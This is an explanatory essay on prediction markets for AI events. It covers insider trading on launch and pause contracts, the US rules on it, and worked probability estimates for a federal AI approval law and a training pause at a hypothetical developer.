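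They also tested whether following particular accounts would improve forecasts, including new accounts, very large ones and ones with a record of good timing. Once they took current prices into account, no group's recent purchases helped predict whether an event would happen within days. Copying suspected insiders may have worked for a few traders before the strikes on Iran, but it doesn't seem a reliable way to forecast.

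A forecaster can still learn more from the prices by comparing contracts with different deadlines. Suppose contracts on Heron cost 20 cents for a release by March 1, 50 cents for April 1 and 80 cents for July 1. These prices imply a 30% chance of a release in March and another 30% chance of one between April 1 and July 1. Someone who saw only the 80-cent contract might think the launch was close. Even this method gives many false alarms. When Fan and colleagues used it to warn of geopolitical events within the next week, and set the threshold low enough to catch half of them, only about one warning in four was right.

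Whether a price moves early enough to be useful depends on what the reader has to do. A journalist can use an hour's notice of Heron's launch. A company that has built its product on an older Northgate model may need six weeks to test a new one, so a price that jumps two days before the launch is almost useless to it.

### Bets on OpenAI and Anthropic

In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser in October 2025, 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the right outcome, according to figures that the data firm Unusual Whales gave to Wired. It is suspicious that all 13 accounts were new, though strangers could conceivably have made the same bet independently, since rumors of a browser had circulated for months. Polysights, a tool partly funded by Polymarket, also flagged trades on the browser.

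OpenAI's dismissal of an employee is better evidence that staff do trade, because the company investigated and concluded that the employee had used confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not publicly identify the employee or the trades, so outsiders can't check how early the bets were placed or whether they moved a price.

In June 2026, after the US export-control directive had taken Claude Fable 5 off the market, traders bet on when it would return. The price reportedly jumped from 15% to 60% within an hour. That multiplies the odds by 8.5, so the jump was justified only if traders had seen evidence 8.5 times as likely to appear if the model was going to return by the deadline as if it was not. A tip from a Commerce Department official could be that strong, but traders copying someone who had misread a social media post could have produced the same jump.

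Fable came back after nearly three weeks, so a contract with a mid-July deadline would have paid out, but one with a mid-June deadline would not. The return doesn't show that an insider caused the jump, because an outsider could also have guessed that a government would not keep a leading American product off the market for long.

Another contract, on whether Anthropic would pause training in October 2026, reportedly traded at 40%. Anthropic does not seem to have announced a pause that month, so the contract should have resolved "no", giving the 40% forecast a squared error of 0.16. A forecast based on how rarely companies pause would have had a much smaller error. Traders might have taken the high price as a sign that somebody at Anthropic knew something, but people overpaying for "yes" in a market with few traders could also explain it.

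### Whether insiders should be allowed to trade

Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, has long argued that a market meant to produce forecasts should welcome the people with the best information. In his view, the organization that owns a secret is responsible for keeping it, not the market.

Macey and Enriques compare prediction markets with the stock market, where insider trading can raise companies' cost of capital and take money from people's retirement savings. A prediction market doesn't finance companies, and its only useful product is the price. They therefore see the jump in the Nobel contract's price as the market working properly, although the Nobel Institute had good reason to look for the leak.

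But these defenders of informed trading do not think that Northgate's staff should be free to bet on Heron. They would keep punishing people who break a duty of confidence, and they accept that contracts on corporate events may deserve the same scrutiny as shares. They would also ban contracts on outcomes that a trader can influence. Heron's launch date seems to be one, because a few executives control it and an engineer can delay it. They might therefore abolish the market on Heron.

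The clearest objection to insider trading is that the information belongs to someone else. Northgate may have spent months keeping its date from a rival, and an employee who bets on it gives away part of the secret for a few thousand dollars. The more useful the price is to forecasters, the more damage this does, because rivals can see the price too. If the secret is military, people may die as a result. David Szakonyi of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective points out that if traders can spot suspected insiders in real time, so can foreign intelligence agencies.

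A second objection is that ordinary traders lose money to people who already know the answer. This is unfair, but the suspected insiders in the June version of Gómez-Cram's study took only 1.3% of profits, so most losing traders lost to someone else. The larger risk is probably that people stop trading when they suspect the other side knows the answer. In the earlier example, the spread grew from ten cents to almost fifty as the insiders' share of orders rose from a tenth to a half.

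Insiders who can trade may also try to keep information secret for longer. If Northgate's head of marketing is still buying contracts, she has a reason to postpone the announcement that would end her profits. The public would then get a slightly more accurate price but a later announcement, which would leave most people worse off.

### The rules in December 2026

US law does not require traders to have equal information. The main provision is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which bans fraud, including trading on private information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. An engineer who bets on Heron after promising to keep the date secret probably breaks the rule, while a stranger who overhears her on a train and places the same bet probably does not.

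Enforcement began only in 2026. In February the CFTC warned that two traders whom Kalshi had disciplined, a video editor and a political candidate, might have broken the rule. In April prosecutors charged Van Dyke in the first US criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. In May prosecutors and the CFTC brought cases against a Google engineer, who they say made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unreleased list of the year's top searches. The Google case is the closest precedent for an employee of an AI company, since the alleged secret was corporate rather than military.

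Kalshi and Polymarket changed their rules early in the year to bar employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. A company can also forbid its staff to trade contracts tied to its partners and competitors, but few of the firms Semafor contacted had any explicit policy. Without one, an employee may not realize that she could lose her job over a $200 bet on a launch.

By August, members of Congress had introduced at least eight bills on the subject. Two of them, both called the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, would ban federal officials and staff from trading on private information. They could stop a Commerce Department official from betting on an export order, but they would not cover Northgate's engineers. Mitts and Ofir doubt that the House version would have prevented the cases they studied, because some of the suspected traders were already subject to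 other laws and others had no connection to the US government.

The CFTC has since approved two new rules. It announced the first on November 23 (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and that the new reporting system starts on January 29, 2027. The identity data should make investigations easier. Polymarket's public blockchain shows every trade, but investigators have to find out who owns the account, and then whether the owner had inside information and a duty to keep it secret.

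The second rule, which the CFTC approved on December 4, sets out how the agency will decide whether a contract is against the public interest. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the test applies to contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. The CFTC will weigh benefits such as better prices against the risks of manipulation and inside information. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. In June, the agency had proposed treating war contracts as highly likely to fail the test, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*.

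Model launches, training pauses and export orders are not on that list, so the December rule should not affect most AI contracts. It also applies only to exchanges that the CFTC regulates. A trader who wants to bet on secret information may use an offshore site with weaker checks, and the best-informed prices would then be on the markets that forecasters can trust least.

### What a ban costs in accuracy

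When insiders obey a ban, the public loses the information their trades would have added to the price. For Heron, seeing the secret minutes improves the expected Brier score by 0.16, so the public loses at most that much, and only from the time the trades would have moved the price. If the insiders would have traded only in the last 40 hours of a 59-day contract, the improvement averaged over the contract's life is about 0.005, and a forecaster who needs a number in February would gain nothing from their trades.

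The Polymarket studies also suggest that forecasts lose little accuracy on average when insiders are absent. Gómez-Cram and colleagues' April version found that trading by suspected insiders did not significantly reduce pricing errors. Fan and colleagues found that no group of accounts added information beyond current prices, though their test would miss any information that insiders had already put into those prices.

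But these records come mostly from people who had reason to hide their trading. If trading were legal, Northgate's staff might bet openly and a month earlier, which would raise the average improvement for Heron to about 0.08. Northgate would then have a strong reason to tell fewer employees the date, which would remove some of the benefit. We don't know how far the company would restrict that information.

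Researchers could directly test how insiders affect prices by comparing how early prices moved before AI launches in 2025 with how early they move now that both large exchanges ban trading by company employees. There are only a few dozen launches to compare, and companies may have become better at keeping secrets, so the test would detect only a large effect.

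## Two forecasts worked through

A forecaster with no insider to ask can still write down what is public, guess at what is hidden and calculate a probability. The calculation for a new law, which hundreds of legislators have to pass largely in public, differs from the one for a training pause, which a few executives can decide on in private. In both examples, the counts of bills and laws are real, but the probabilities for individual steps are illustrative.

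### Wording the questions

A question should name the actor, the act, the deadline and the source that will be used to resolve it. "The US restricts the release of a model" leaves the act unclear. It could mean that officials order a company not to release the model, or that the company agrees to their request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. President Trump's voluntary vetting order in June gave officials no authority to approve or block launches, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In early December, six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. These pledges are also voluntary, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

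None of this counts if the question requires a legal order. If cooperation under pressure is enough, the answer may already be yes.

"Northgate pauses training" is just as vague. It could mean that the company stops one training run for six weeks to repair a fault, or that it stops all its large runs because it thinks they are dangerous. Support for slowing down is also different from a pause. Representative Whitesides's office describes a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not promise to stop anything themselves.

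Tighter versions of the two questions might be:

- Will a federal statute that forbids developers to release certain advanced AI models until a government body approves them become law by December 31, 2027, according to the National Archives' list of public laws?
- Will Northgate announce on its website, between December 7, 2026 and March 7, 2027, that it is stopping all training runs above 10²⁶ operations for at least 30 days because of safety concerns?

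The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from a July bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), the total includes both the original training run and any substantial later modification. Outsiders can't count Northgate's operations, so the second question depends on what the company announces.

If Congress passes a bill in the last days of 2027 and the president signs it in January 2028, the answer is no. The president approved at least four bills between January 4 and 6, 2025, after the 118th Congress had ended.

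### The bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Status | Who tests the models | Approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | New Senate bill | Independent organizations | Yes |
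| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft, one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | Arguable: models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | No Republican formally on it | Independent organizations | No, and it sets no binding federal safety standards |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about the new version.

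If officials take no action, a company can launch a model under a law that lets them block releases, but not under one that requires their approval. The question counts only an approval requirement, so several similar proposals would not qualify. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one of these, a September draft. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes another, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

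Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The question therefore shouldn't name the MONITOR Act or any other current bill. It should also use the date the law is enacted, not the date it takes effect, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, well after the deadline.

### A base rate for new laws

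Members of the 118th Congress introduced 10,617 bills and joint resolutions in the first year and 5,937 in the second, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* for each year (2024, 2026). The National Archives lists 34 public laws from the first year (*118th Congress*) and 240 from the second. In total, 274 of the 16,554 proposals became law, or 1.7%.

However, the deadline falls at the end of the next Congress's first year. Only 34 of the 10,617 proposals from the first year of the 118th Congress (0.3%) became law within that year. A forecaster who used the two-year figure would start with a probability about five times too high.

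Neither figure fits a major AI bill well. Many of the laws were easy to pass, such as one that named a veterans' clinic and another that allowed electronic duck stamps. A licensing system for AI will face much stronger opposition, but congressional leaders will also give it far more attention than they give most bills, which die without a hearing. The rate also applies to a single bill, while the question resolves yes if any of several bills passes.

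### Forecasting each step

A forecaster can break the usual path to a law into steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The table compares illustrative chances for an AI approval bill with rough rates for House bills in the 118th Congress. The last row uses all laws and vetoes, not only House bills.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Rate in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
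| A committee approves a bill | 0.4 | 8% |
| The House passes it | 0.5 | 79% |
| The Senate passes it | 0.4 | 27% |
| The president signs it | 0.7 | 95% |

Multiplying the illustrative chances gives

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

The committee figure is far above 8% because Democrats won both chambers in November and will choose the committee chairs. But leading Democrats are mostly asking for less than approval or licensing. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asks the next leader to support third-party evaluation and to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves.

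The 79% for the House is too high for this purpose, partly because some bills reach the floor without going through a committee. Of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee since the start of summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That record is also a poor guide, because some of the bills had waited only weeks and the House will have new leaders in January. The forecast of 0.5 is a compromise between the two rates.

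Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Hickenlooper's letter puts the Democrats at up to 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. There are signs of Republican interest. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own. Still, the Senate passed only 19 House bills in 2023, about a tenth of those the House had passed. A 40% chance of Senate passage before the end of 2027 seems high.

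The chance of a signature shows why each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. President Trump might be unlikely to sign a typical Democratic licensing bill, but a bill that reaches him will already have won over several Republican senators, perhaps because the White House dropped its objections. Hashim and colleagues also say that the MONITOR Act in effect formalizes what the administration already does.

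The steps make it easy to update the forecast. If a committee approves a bill, the forecast rises from 5.6% to 14%. It rises to 28% if the House then passes the bill, and to 70% if the Senate does too.

### Other routes to a law

The four steps leave out some ways to make a law. For example, Congress can add an approval requirement to a larger bill it has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill. Official counts miss these cases. Howerter (2024), in *2023 congressional recap*, notes that the tally of 34 enacted bills excludes those that became law as part of other legislation.

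Congress can also skip committees in an emergency. On May 29, 2023, a member introduced a bill to raise the debt ceiling. The House passed it on May 31, the Senate on June 1, and the president signed it on June 3. Congress might act as quickly after a serious AI accident.

Suppose the chance of a law through a larger bill is 3% and the chance through an emergency bill is 2%, counting only cases where the usual route hasn't already produced one. The total is then

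0.056 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.106.

The other routes nearly double the forecast, although the 3% and 2% rest on even less evidence than the chances in the table. With a Senate figure of 0.2, which seems more realistic, the total would be about 8%.

If a power to block releases counted as an approval requirement, many more bills would qualify. Raising the committee and House figures to 0.6 each to allow for this would increase the estimate for the usual route from 5.6% to about 10%.

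### Whether splitting a question helps

Splitting a problem into parts clearly helps with some kinds of estimate. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. This is only indirect evidence about forecasting whether a law will pass, because the participants estimated quantities, not the chance of a political decision.

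People overrate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, which is one argument for multiplying out the steps. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed 48% of the time.

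But multiplying can also give much too low a figure. In August 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by listing six stages and assuming a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives several stages has shown he is stronger than he looked. If the chance was 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the total would be 16%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

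The AI law could easily produce the same mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI accident in 2027, which would affect every step:

| | Committee | House | Senate | Signature | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (20%) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| No accident (80%) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.12 |

The average chances for the four steps are the same as the illustrative chances from before, but the chance of a law is 12%. A bill that clears committee has probably done so because there was an accident, which also makes the House more likely to pass it. A forecaster who simply multiplies the four averages ignores what the earlier steps reveal and gets 5.6%, less than half the right answer.

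Listing alternative routes tends to push forecasts the other way. In a 1994 study, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students what share of deaths were due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. A forecaster who keeps thinking of new ways an AI law could pass can likewise end up with too high a total.

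A sensible check is to write down an overall forecast before splitting the question. If that forecast is 15% and the steps give 5.6%, she should look for a route she left out or a step she judged in isolation before deciding which figure to trust.

### A training pause at Northgate

A chain of steps is much less useful for the pause, because outsiders can't see any of the steps. The forecaster can instead list the situations Northgate might secretly be in, give each a probability, and estimate the chance of an announcement in each.

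| Northgate's hidden state | Weight | Chance of an announcement within three months | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has already decided to pause | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Is considering it | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Is not considering it | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.102 |

The forecast is about 10%, even though no possible state of Northgate has a 10% chance of leading to an announcement. Nearly half of that probability comes from a state that the forecaster thinks is very unlikely.

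Now suppose a reliable newspaper reports that Northgate's board has discussed a pause. The forecaster thinks such a report had a 50% chance of appearing if the company had decided to pause, 20% if it was considering it, and 2% if it wasn't. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 0.025, 0.05 and 0.014. Dividing these by their total, 0.089, gives new weights of 28%, 56% and 16%. The forecast becomes

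0.28 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.01 ≈ 0.37.

A rumor on social media should move the forecast much less, since people post such rumors about companies that have no plans to pause. If the three chances were 10%, 8% and 5%, the forecast would rise only to about 15%. The forecaster should also ask whether Northgate leaked the story on purpose, perhaps to reassure regulators, because a company that isn't considering a pause might do that too.

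### How the forecast should change with time

Like the price of Heron's contract, the forecast should fall with every day that passes without an announcement. The simplest model assumes a constant rate r per month. Divide a period of T months into n short slices, each with a chance of rT/n. The chance of no announcement in any slice is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rT) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one announcement is therefore

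P = 1 − exp(−rT).

For P = 0.102 and T = 3, the rate is −ln(0.898)/3, or about 0.036 a month. With one month left, the forecast should be 1 − exp(−0.036), or about 3.5%.

The hidden states make it fall faster. If Northgate had already decided to pause, it would probably have announced it within two months, so silence is evidence that it hadn't. The table applies a separate constant rate to each state and updates the weights as time passes.

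| Time left without an announcement | One constant rate | Three hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Two months | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| One month | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| One week | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The constant-rate formula also helps check whether a forecast is plausible. A 10.2% chance in three months implies a 35% chance in a year, which seems high for a company that has never paused. With weights of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89, the three-month forecast would be 3.8% and the yearly one 14%, which is easier to believe. The 40% price on Anthropic pausing in October 2026 seems even less plausible, since the same chance every month would make a pause within a year almost certain.

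For a question about whether any of six leading developers would pause, each with a 3.8% chance of doing so, the forecast would be about 21% if they decided independently and 3.8% if either all or none would pause. Some executives say they would pause only if their competitors did, so the forecast should probably be well below 21%.

The forecast for the AI law shouldn't assume a constant rate, because Congress often leaves bills until the end of the year. Of the 34 laws from the first year of the 118th Congress, the president signed 12 between December 19 and 26, 2023, including the annual defense bill. A constant rate would have predicted fewer than one in those eight days. If the House has passed an approval bill by November 2027, the forecast shouldn't fall much just because only weeks remain. If no committee has approved one by then, it should fall a lot, and most of the remaining probability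 should come from the chance that the defense bill includes the measure.

### Recording what the pool cannot know

The forecaster has to publish one number to get a Brier score, but 10% alone leaves out the most useful part of her reasoning. She could instead publish "10%: about 90% if Northgate has already decided, 20% if it is considering a pause, 1% if neither". An employee or journalist who learned which state was true could then correct the forecast at once. Learning the state would lower the expected Brier score from 0.092 to 0.051, by the earlier variance formula. A range such as "5% to 20%" would help less, because readers couldn't tell whether it reflected doubt about the weights or a fact that only Northgate knows.

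A forecaster who is unsure about the weights can find out which guesses matter most by changing one input at a time and keeping the others fixed. If she changes a weight in the Northgate example, she also adjusts the weight on "not considering" so that the total stays at 1.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Law: committee approves | 0.2 to 0.7 | 2.8% to 9.8% |
| Law: House passes | 0.4 to 0.7 | 4.5% to 7.8% |
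| Law: Senate passes | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.4% to 8.4% |
| Law: president signs | 0.4 to 0.9 | 3.2% to 7.2% |
| Pause: weight on "already decided" | 0.01 to 0.10 | 7% to 15% |
| Pause: weight on "considering" | 0.10 to 0.40 | 7% to 13% |
| Pause: chance if considering | 0.05 to 0.40 | 6% to 15% |
| Pause: chance if already decided | 0.60 to 0.99 | 9% to 11% |

The rows for the law cover only the usual route. Halving any one of its four probabilities halves the result, so the most important ones are those the forecaster is least sure of, which here are the probabilities for the committee and the Senate. She can reduce some of that uncertainty by counting likely votes and asking congressional staff what the new chairs plan to do.

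For the pause forecast, it matters whether Northgate has decided to stop and how often companies that consider a pause go through with it. It matters much less whether a company that has decided to stop would announce it with a 60% or a 99% chance. A well-placed source could say whether Northgate has decided. Even Northgate's executives would find it hard to estimate how often companies go through with a pause, because they have never paused before.
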